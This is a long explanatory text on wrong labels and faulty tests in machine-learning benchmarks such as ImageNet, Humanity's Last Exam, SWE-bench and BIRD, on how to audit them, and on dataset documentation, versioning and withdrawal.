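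Differences in *r* can be large. On the images whose labels Northcutt and colleagues had corrected, the model that best matched the original labels fell from first to 29th of 34 when scored against the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a small older model, rose from last to first. These changes in rank probably exaggerate the effect, because a ResNet-50 had flagged those images and suggested the new labels, which favours models similar to it.

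Guo's correction of ImageNet-Hard tests the objection on a benchmark with many wrong labels. It covers the 4,767 ImageNet images that contain an object from at least one class, and accepts as correct only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators found. The best model's accuracy rose by 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3% (95% confidence interval for the change −0.2 to 2.2), and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model gained credit for about 26% of its original errors and lost credit for 13% of its original successes, so its result changed on more than one image in six, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

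The results also depend on the scoring rule. When Guo added the new classes but still accepted the original labels, the best model's score on the wider set of 5,464 images rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This rule still gives models credit for repeating wrong labels.

The ranking may have stayed mostly the same after correction partly because most of the models were trained in similar ways. Of Guo's 103 models, 81 had learned from ImageNet's training labels, so they probably make similar mistakes. The other 22 match images to text. On the ImageNet half of the benchmark, they had scored 12.5 points below what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict, and correction reduced this gap to 8.4 points. Correcting labels can therefore change how different kinds of model compare, even if most of the ranking stays the same.

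Rankings should hold when errors are few or unrelated to the models' answers, and when the gaps between models are large. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models, reports that flipping labels at random left rankings stable, but notes that this does not rule out systematic bias. Rankings are less reliable when scores are close or when only some models learned from labels with the same errors as the test set, as when SigLIP2-g overtook EfficientNetV2 under ReImageNet's labels. Outside image classification, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that corrections changed rankings substantially.

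Someone choosing between two models can compare them without relabelling the whole benchmark. When both models give the same answer for an image, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the images on which they differ can affect which model is better. If they differ on 1,000 of 10,000 images, it is enough to check the labels of those 1,000, or of a random sample of them.

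## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests in language model benchmarks

A wrong answer in a language model benchmark is often much harder to spot than a kayak labelled "canoe", because the questions are meant to be difficult even for experts. Other benchmarks mark a model's code by running tests on it, and the tests can be wrong too. Since 2024, auditors have found faults in a large share of several well-known benchmarks. The typical fault depends on how the benchmark was made.

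### Expert questions that models failed

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from many academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes each question as having an unambiguous, verifiable answer. Scale Labs reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

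According to AgentWiki's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's makers discarded any question that leading models could solve and did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. A question could therefore survive because it was hard or because its listed answer was wrong. Guo measured the same error enrichment in image benchmarks.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search scientific literature, estimated that published research contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and put the figure at 18%. According to Wikipedia's article on the benchmark, this check was a partial replication, and the makers then launched HLE-Rolling, a continually revised version.

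The two figures differ partly because the makers also included health questions and used different reviewers. FutureHouse also looked for conflicts with published research, while the makers looked for experts who disagreed with the answer. These criteria can give different results, for example when a paper contradicts an answer that most specialists accept, or when specialists reject an answer that no paper addresses. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole exam, much of which is mathematics.

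### Sorting all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its reference solution, and several models attempted the question eight times. Internal reviewers then accepted 668 items unchanged. For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final reviewer chose between or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" group, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

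The 73% figure for HLE includes questions that may not be faulty. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so an engineering question may be "uncertain" just because nobody on the project could settle it. Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the reference solution, which does not affect scores. Among the mathematics questions that the reviewers did not accept unchanged, 66% had a faulty solution but only 37% had a wrong answer.

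The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many items had faults that matter for scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only items whose question or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only items. If its results on unchanged items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95 / 38.0, or about 26%, of all text-only items. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. This share includes questions whose only fault was garbled notation, so it isn't the share of wrong answers.

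Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. But the question described a check on a working program, where an engineer might well see a rate slightly below 1.

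The table shows the effect on five of the models.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

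The ranking stays the same because the models were fairly far apart and all of them gained between 8 and 12 points. The changed items were also relatively easy. After the repair, Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly but only about 24% of the rest, and GPT-5.2 answered 52% and about 40%. A failure screen would produce this pattern, since a correctly marked question had to be hard to pass it, while a wrongly marked one could be of any difficulty. But there are other possible explanations. The rest includes the uncertain items, some of which probably have wrong answer keys. The reviewers also saw the models' answers while deciding on repairs, which may have biased some corrections towards those answers.

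HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, replaced the original exam with it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, with 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. The announcement gives the new size and balance but no error rate, list of corrections or account of how the makers chose the questions. The 68% therefore can't be compared with older HLE scores, and it is unclear how much of the remaining 32% is due to errors in the answer key. This matters more as scores rise, because those errors make up a growing share of a model's apparent failures.

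### Code changes written for colleagues

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, using tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's description of a problem and the code as it was before a developer fixed it, but never sees the tests its fix has to pass. Some of these tests came with the developer's fix, and others are older tests that check that everything else still works.

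The developers wrote those tests for their own fixes, often after long discussions with colleagues. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a user had complained that a program ignored a setting. The test required the program to display a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a later discussion. A model given only the complaint could hardly have guessed that wording.

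OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. The screening removed 68.3% of them, most often because the tests might reject valid solutions. A single serious objection was enough to exclude a task, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably removed some sound ones. OpenAI then assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

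Many faults had survived even this screening. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. In one of these tasks, the developer had fixed three problems at once, but the description included only one.

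The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that nobody reviewed. If no model could pass the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce parts of task descriptions or solutions from memory. Besides lowering every model's score, overly strict tests therefore gave an advantage to models that had been trained on the solutions.

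### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents repeatedly investigated each flagged task, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers judged each task before looking at the filter's analysis, and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

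The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A test that rejects a good solution leaves an obvious trace, such as an error about a missing name, but to notice one that checks too little, a reviewer has to think of a bad solution that would pass it.

The best model's score of 80.3% is itself a sign of trouble. The model passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56. Weak tests could explain many of these passes but not all, since the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. OpenAI had found some signs of memorised solutions in SWE-bench Pro, though far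 fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

### How strict and weak tests distort scores

Suppose a model writes a correct program for a share *a* of the tasks. If the tests reject a share *s* of correct programs and accept a share *w* of wrong ones, then:

measured score = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

If the tests reject 20% of correct solutions (*s*) and accept 20% of wrong ones (*w*), a model that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 38%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30. When both models have the same *s* and *w*, the true gap is always multiplied by 1 − *s* − *w*. A model that has memorised solutions has a lower *s*, so it can outscore a better model.

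A benchmark can also include tests that never run. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated a study in which models judged whether short programs were correct. For one group of programs, the original checking code defined the tests but did not run them. Farrag ran them, along with stricter public tests, and excluded programs whose labels the tests did not confirm. Further checks still found defects in 79 programs that had passed. When asked to explain and fix faults, the models had wrongly rejected 20.3% of the correct programs under the original scoring. The rate was 5.9% on the audited programs with corrected labels, though this set also counted repeated programs only once.

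### Queries for unfamiliar databases

In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a model turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Annotators write each question and a reference query, and the model's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference. Annotators need to know SQL, the database and its subject, and a mistake about any of these can produce a reference query that runs without errors but returns the wrong answer.

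*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* describes how four researchers at the University of Illinois audited two text-to-SQL benchmarks. An agent based on o3 checked each reference query by running up to 30 of its own, then wrote a report. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every case the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. They then searched the same databases for similar mistakes and added errors from an earlier audit.

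The team found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 examples, but only 121 had public reference queries. In both benchmarks, about 58% of the faulty examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or its structure. For example, one query used a post's editors when the question asked about its owner. Other annotators lacked subject knowledge, including one who took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten. About 30% of the faulty BIRD examples and 24% of the Spider ones had ambiguous questions, so a definition of error that excluded ambiguity would give lower rates.

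BIRD's makers had used two independent annotators and an expert reviewer. An earlier audit of the same examples had found errors in only 32% of them. The agent found 86% of those errors and many others, but about one in six of the BIRD examples it flagged had no errors.

### Sixteen systems on 100 corrected examples

To measure the effect on rankings, the Illinois team randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 examples in BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them. It then ran 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected samples.

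| System | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The average change was five places and the largest was nine. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, gaining credit on 26 examples and losing it on seven. In five of those 26, the annotators had left an instruction to count each item only once out of their query. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had left it out of two of the same five, and lost credit when the team corrected the annotators' queries.

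With 100 examples, each one is worth one percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 62% runs from about 52% to 71%. Closely matched systems can easily change places by chance. GSR fell nine places although its score rose slightly. The improvement in CHESS is too large and one-sided to be sampling error, but the exact ranks would probably change with another 100 examples.

The team defends the sample by noting that the systems' order on the uncorrected 100 examples closely matched their order on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between the systems' rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 examples was only 0.32. With 16 systems, a plausible range for the 0.32 is about −0.2 to 0.7, so the corrections clearly changed the ranking, but nobody knows how much they would change it on all 1,534 examples.

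The corrected version is also a somewhat different test. The team rewrote 19 questions and added records to the databases for six examples so that wrong queries would no longer return the right result by luck. It also revised examples for up to three rounds to reach agreement with its o3-based agent. This process may favour systems that write queries as o3 would. Corrections raised every model's HLE score by a similar amount, whereas correcting the text-to-SQL benchmark lowered the scores of four of the 16 systems and raised CHESS's by 19 points.

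### Running an audit

These projects suggest a workable procedure. A model or agent first screens every item, running code or searching sources where it can. Experts then review the flagged items independently and record their judgement before they see the model's, as OpenAI's engineers did. Another expert decides the disputed cases. Items that nobody can settle go into an uncertain group, so the auditors can report scores with and without them.

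As with image labels, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the items the screen did not flag, which most of these audits did not do.

| Benchmark | Items people reviewed | Faulty items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | At least 27% or 34% of 731 |
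| BIRD Mini-Dev | Flagged items and similar ones | 263 | At least 53% of 498 |

The minimums hold only if the reviewers were right. If engineers had checked a random 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro and found five broken, they could have estimated that about 22 of the 445 were broken and added those to their count of 249, bringing the total to 37% of the benchmark.

Another problem with checking only the items that models fail is that it finds good answers marked wrong but misses bad answers marked right, so the corrections can only raise scores. The text-to-SQL audit, which corrected a random sample of 100 examples, shows how large this effect could be. On average, a system gained credit on 16.4 examples and lost it on 8.0, a net gain of about 8 points. Reviewing only each system's failures would have shown a gain of about 16 points. A company auditing a benchmark on which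 it reports its own models' scores has a particular reason to check the successes too.

Benchmark makers still screen out problems that models reliably solve. Artificial Analysis now scores models on 40 of the 70 physics problems in the CritPt v2 benchmark, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in every attempt. The CritPt team had revised the problems, which should reduce the number of wrong answer keys. But if three of the 70 problems still had wrong keys and all three survived the screen, the share of problems with wrong keys would rise from about 4% to 7.5%.

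Auditors should also publish a log of their changes with the rest of a benchmark's documentation. It should be like the log for category definitions, but also give the version in which each change took effect. Zhai and colleagues released such records for HLE, so others can dispute a correction such as the one on speculative decoding.

If a benchmark's maker publishes the corrected answers, models may later train on them. Partly for this reason, makers increasingly keep their test sets private, but then outsiders can't check them. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark unpublished. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, but *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version from a month later, which addressed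 errors in 42%. The owner of a private benchmark can let outside experts review it in confidence, then publish the number of faults and the identifiers of the affected items without revealing any answers.

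## Writing the documentation and keeping it current

People who use a dataset rarely meet the people who made it, so the makers have to write down what they know about its sources, categories, annotators and errors. The best-known format is the datasheet, a document in which the makers answer a standard set of questions about the dataset.

### The datasheet and its seven groups of questions

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers use it to decide whether the part suits a circuit. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too. Unlike the voltage a capacitor can withstand, a team's reasons for choosing one website over another can't be measured, so a dataset's datasheet consists mostly of answers that only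 its makers can give. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating these answers because they also want the questions to make the dataset's makers think about what they are doing.

| Group | What the questions cover | When to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, makers, funders | During planning |
| Composition | What each example is, sampling, labels, known errors, sensitive content | After collection |
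| Collection process | Methods, dates, who did the work and for what pay, notice and consent | After collection |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the makers did, and whether the raw data and software are available | After these steps |
| Uses | Past uses, possible uses, uses to avoid | Before release |
| Distribution | Recipients, licence, identifier | Before release |
| Maintenance | Maintainer, errata, updates, old versions | Before release |

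The questions are best read before it is time to answer them. A template that Microsoft distributes for Gebru and colleagues recommends reading all seven groups before collecting any data. One question is whether the people in the data agreed to its use, and a team that first reads it after collection may have no way to ask them. Another is whether the makers kept the raw data. If the forum company reads that question in time, it will keep its annotators' separate votes.

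Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over about two years. They filled in datasheets for two existing datasets, then tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. Because of what they saw there, they reworded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. Many still begin with "is" or "does", but a request for a description follows, so a bare "yes" looks unfinished. A maker can still answer with a bare "no", and if the question is about errors, a reader can't tell from that answer whether anyone looked for them.

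The early version also had a separate section on legal and ethical matters. Gebru and colleagues deleted it and moved its questions to the relevant stages, because product teams were more likely to answer them there. They don't explain the difference, but the person who collected the data can probably answer a question about consent better than whoever has to complete a page headed "ethics". On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for relevant facts, such as the exact wording that people consented to. An engineer can paste in a consent form without judging whether it satisfies the law. All this comes from the team's experience with the forms, and the paper gives no counts.

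"Datasheets for Datasets" gives labelling surprisingly little attention. The group of questions that covers it has three main ones: what the makers did to the data, whether they saved the raw data, and whether their software is available. None of the seven groups includes a question about how many people labelled each example, how often they agreed or how the makers combined their votes. The forum company could answer every question and still leave out the voting rule that determines whether Model A or Model B wins. Gebru and colleagues expect makers to add their own questions, and the three missing ones about labelling are the obvious additions.

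### A datasheet for the forum, done badly and done well

The table below gives two versions of part of the forum company's datasheet. We assume that the company kept the votes and marked which comments came from the random half of its sample.

| Question | Poor answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To detect online abuse. | To help moderators of an English-language gardening forum find comments that break its rules. Polite condescension does not break them. |
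| Is it a sample, and is it representative? | Yes, of forum comments. | No. Half the 10,000 comments are random and half are ones that readers had reported. A column marks which. Threads where everyone joined in the abuse are rare in the reported half. |
| What are the labels? | Abusive or acceptable. | "Abusive" means that at least two of three annotators chose it, seeing the comment without its thread. This gives 2% of the random half and 20% of the reported half. A separate file has every vote. |
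| Are there errors? | None known. | Yes. Of 200 randomly chosen "abusive" labels, 14 were on comments that only quote an insult to complain about it. These labels are still in the file. |
| How did you clean the data? | Standard cleaning. | By deleting repeated comments and any under four words, including 39 of 40 copies of one insult. The company has kept the originals. |
| What should nobody use it for? | Illegal purposes. | Detecting harassment campaigns, or moderating another forum without first checking the labels on its comments. |
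| Will you update it? | As needed. | Yes, with a new version number and a list of changed labels. Old versions stay online. Write to the moderation team's shared address. |

Only one of the poor answers is plainly false (the claim to be representative), but a reader can't do much with the rest. The company with the teenage video-game players learns from the useful answers that it needs to label some of its own comments first. A researcher studying harassment campaigns learns that the cleaning removed the evidence, and can ask for the originals.

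The datasheet shows readers that they can estimate how common abuse is on the forum from the random half of the file, where the figure is 2%, plus or minus about 0.4 percentage points. Without the datasheet, they might use the file's overall figure of 11%. The random half still leaves out very short comments and repeats.

A developer comparing two models can use the answer about errors. If 7% of the "abusive" labels are wrong, about eight of the 110 in the test set are wrong, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence that one model is better. A developer who thinks one vote should be enough to flag a comment can recalculate the labels from the votes.

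### Data statements, nutrition labels and data cards

In *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage*, Lee (2022) lists several forms of dataset documentation that have received wide attention and points out that they serve different people. Practitioners may use documentation to check compliance, other developers may use it to decide whether to train on the data, and people whose data is in the dataset may use it to seek redress. No single document is likely to suit all of them.

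Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed the data statement in 2018 for language data, where it matters who is speaking. A system trained on newspaper Danish may fail on teenagers' messages, and an annotator may misread a dialect. According to *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022), the long form has seven parts: the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety, the speakers' demographics, the annotators' demographics, the speech situation, the characteristics of the text, and an appendix on provenance.

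*DaN+* (2021), which presents a dataset of names in Danish text, includes a completed data statement. The annotators were three students and one faculty member, aged 25 to 40, all native speakers of Danish or German. The appendix links the news texts to the older dataset they came from and gives its licence. The entry for the people who wrote the texts is mostly "unknown", as it will be for much text from the web. The standard parts also don't cover how the makers defined their categories, how often annotators agreed or who will maintain the dataset. Makers can add entries, as *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) did for recruitment and pay (at least £16 an hour).

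*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) notes that writing a data statement for an old dataset is still worthwhile, though some information will have been lost.

Dataset nutrition labels and data cards are for readers with less time. A nutrition label is a short standard summary for someone choosing among datasets. A data card is a structured summary of what people on a project need to know at different points in the dataset's life. Gebru and colleagues describe the data card that Google released with its Open Images collection as a lightweight datasheet. Either can describe the sources, labels and annotators, but a summary has little room for the full category definitions or the instructions to annotators, so it works best with a link to a longer document.

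Some subjects need their own forms. Lee wrote the checklist for libraries and archives partly because how a collection is digitised can affect how a model performs on it, and none of the general forms was designed for such collections. A general form might miss the stamped codes in RVL-CDIP, for example.

### Croissant and its responsible AI fields

All these documents are prose, which software can't easily search or compare. The Croissant format, by contrast, is machine-readable and builds on Schema.org, the vocabulary websites use to describe their contents to search engines. *Croissant* (2024) divides a description into four layers, from general details such as name and version to the meaning of the data for machine learning. Together, they specify which files make up the dataset, what each column contains, which column is the label and which examples belong to the test set. A search engine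 can then find the dataset, and common machine learning software can load it without custom code.

The basic format includes little about how people made the data. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, added 20 fields for this, including collection methods, missing data, known biases and a maintenance plan. Six of the fields cover labelling: the procedure, the platform, the number of labels per item, the annotators' demographics, any software that produced labels, and how the makers turned raw annotations into final labels. The forum's voting rule belongs in that last field, which has no equivalent in a datasheet. The format has no field for annotators' pay, and category definitions have to go into the general description of the labelling procedure.

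One of Jain and colleagues' examples is DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Its makers recruited 123 raters and excluded 19 for low-quality work. The description breaks down the remaining 104 by gender, age group and ethnicity. A reader can see that the exclusion may have affected the ratings and ask whether the 19 were careless or merely disagreed with the others.

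These fields are not fully machine-readable, because 19 of the 20 accept free text. A program can find the entry for labels per item but may treat "three" and "3 per comment" as different answers. Wrong entries can also go unnoticed, even in the paper that introduces the fields. In its example for ROOTS, a huge collection of text for training a language model, the entry for biases mentions safety ratings "for each conversation", which fits DICES and appears to be there by mistake.

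Software can help with the more mechanical fields. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool for generating descriptions of data that can't leave its owner's computers, such as medical records. The tool includes the responsible AI fields only if the user supplies them, presumably because the files don't show who labelled the data or why.

### Eval Factsheets for benchmarks

A benchmark needs documentation of its scoring as well as its data. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes 27 questions in five sections: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is. The section on how it works covers who or what judges the answers. For MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the sample factsheet reports that GPT-4 compares pairs of answers, that the makers swap the order to control for position, and that GPT-4's judgements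 agree with human preferences 80% of the time. A datasheet for MT-Bench's 80 questions could omit these details about scoring.

Bordes and colleagues intend the factsheet to accompany a datasheet. It needs one because none of their three sample factsheets has an entry for the annotators, the licence or the maintainer. The ImageNet factsheet lists the source of its labels only as "human annotated".

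That sample also shows how easily a summary can mislead. It gives ImageNet's size as 14 million images, which is the size of the full database, but the training, validation and test sets it lists are from the competition benchmark and total only 1.35 million. It also gives an estimated label error rate of 5%, with no source or indication of which images the estimate covers. Audits of the validation set have found higher rates. A factsheet should give the source and date of any error rate and define what counts as an error.

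| Form | Main reader | Provenance | Categories | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Someone deciding whether to use a dataset | Sources, sampling, consent, licence | A description of the labels | Who did the work and their pay, but nothing specific on agreement |
| Data statement | Users of language data | Reasons for choosing the texts, and their origin | No part of their own | Demographics |
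| Croissant with responsible AI fields | Search engines and software, then people | Sources, dates, processing steps, licence | Part of the labelling description | Demographics, labels per item, how votes became labels |
| Eval Factsheet | Someone interpreting a score | Makers, date, type of source | The abilities under test | Type of source only |

For a public benchmark, a sensible combination is a datasheet with extra questions on labelling, a factsheet for the scoring, and a Croissant file that links to both.

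### Versions, errata and a maintainer

Even an accurate datasheet goes out of date, sometimes because of changes in the world rather than in the data. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a collection of photographs released in 2007 to test whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. At first the software was too inaccurate to sell. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, report that the best accuracy was 84.5% in 2010 and had since reached 99.9%. Only three of the 38 results listed on LFW's website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 a warning appeared on the site against using LFW to show that a product is ready for sale, because the collection includes too few people from many groups. Its makers had originally presented the variety of its photographs as a strength,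 which it was compared with earlier laboratory collections.

Someone has to be responsible for the documentation. The datasheet includes questions about who maintains the dataset and how to contact them. A shared address at an institution is safer than a student's, since students leave. People should also be able to use it to report security problems, such as tampered files. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, finds that datasheets and similar forms omit security, and proposes adding a section on it.

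When a maker releases a new version, the old one should stay available unless there is a reason to withdraw it. The errata list can take the same form as an auditor's change log, giving each changed example's identifier, old label and new label. If the forum company relabels the comments that only quote an insult, it also has to remove the warning about those labelling errors from the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet with each new version, but admit that this is awkward for datasets that change constantly. Croissant has properties for snapshots and live datasets, which let users state which day's copy they used.

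A version number helps only if readers can tell which dataset a paper means. Peng and colleagues examined how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a stable identifier such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to articles. They could not find three of the datasets. They also tried to work out which dataset each of 446 citations referred to, but failed for 42 and had trouble with about 50 more. Many data repositories issue DOIs, and dataset makers should get one for each version.

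The votes need their own file, with one row per vote that records the comment's identifier, a random code for the annotator, the label, the date and the version of the guidelines. The code lets others see whether one person accounts for most of the dissent. It also links all of each annotator's answers, which is another reason to publish personal details only as totals for the group. Annotators should know before they start that their individual answers will be public.

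### Comparing scores across versions

Scores on a corrected test set are hard to compare with older scores. Bordes and colleagues see the same problem in benchmarks whose questions are regularly replaced. The errata list at least shows how large the problem can be.

Suppose the forum company corrects eight of its 1,000 test labels and removes no comments. Answers on the other 992 comments are scored as before, so no model's score can change by more than 0.8 percentage points. One model's lead over another can change by up to 1.6 points, because one may lose credit for all eight comments while the other gains it. A model that led by two points on the old version will therefore still lead, but a one-point lead may disappear. In general, correcting *k* of *n* labels can change a score by at most *k*/*n* and a lead by at most 2*k*/*n*.

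When the limits are too wide to settle the matter, someone has to score the older models again. If the people who tested a model published its answer to every question, anyone can mark those answers against the corrected key without running the model, even after its company has withdrawn it. Benchmark makers could require a file of these answers with each submitted score. If the new version drops some questions, a fair comparison uses only the questions in both versions. A saved answer may not answer a question that has since been reworded.

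### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Sometimes a dataset's creators decide that nobody should use it. Peng and colleagues studied what happened to two datasets that their creators took down in April 2019 after criticism over privacy and how people were using the data. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of faces for training recognition software, and DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus. They examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative of it, and searched for remaining copies.

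| What Peng and colleagues found by 2021 | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | On two file-sharing and archive sites | None |
| Derived datasets with original images still available | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Official web page | Filler text | Gone |

Scaling the counts up to all the citing papers gives an estimate of about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC in a single year after withdrawal. Most of that use came through derived datasets, and taking down the original does not remove those.

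Withdrawal may have reduced use despite these figures, since some papers from 2020 must describe work that began before April 2019, and nobody knows how many there would have been otherwise. But the creators did little to discourage further use, and someone who found a copy in 2020 had no official notice to stop. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not on any official page. The licences disappeared along with the websites, including Microsoft's, which had prohibited passing on the data or anything derived from it.

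There is little later evidence. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The decline may be real, but the two teams searched differently.

Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset creators state a withdrawal explicitly and make it visible wherever copies or derived datasets remain. The original web address should therefore lead to a page that gives the date, the reason, what people should do with their copies and the terms that still apply. Conferences can help by requiring authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. These steps add to the work of making datasets, which creators told the team was already undervalued.

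Withdrawing a dataset also hinders research. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critical audit of a large image collection, argues that closing datasets after such audits is often a step backwards because it does little about the underlying problems. Crawford and Paglen also object that researchers can't study a dataset that is no longer available, even if systems trained on it are still running. Keeping the documentation public and giving vetted researchers access to the data would address much of this objection.

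Maintainers can also repair a dataset if somebody can find the bad examples. ImageNet's maintainers removed most of its categories of people and kept the rest. The makers of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures with some racist and misogynistic categories, withdrew all of it in 2020. They said that there were too many images to check and that people often couldn't recognise what was in a 32-by-32-pixel picture (*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, 2020).

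### The removal and re-release of LAION-5B

LAION-5B was far larger, but its makers repaired it. LAION, a German non-profit, had assembled 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION took the dataset down at once and urged people with copies to delete or clean them.

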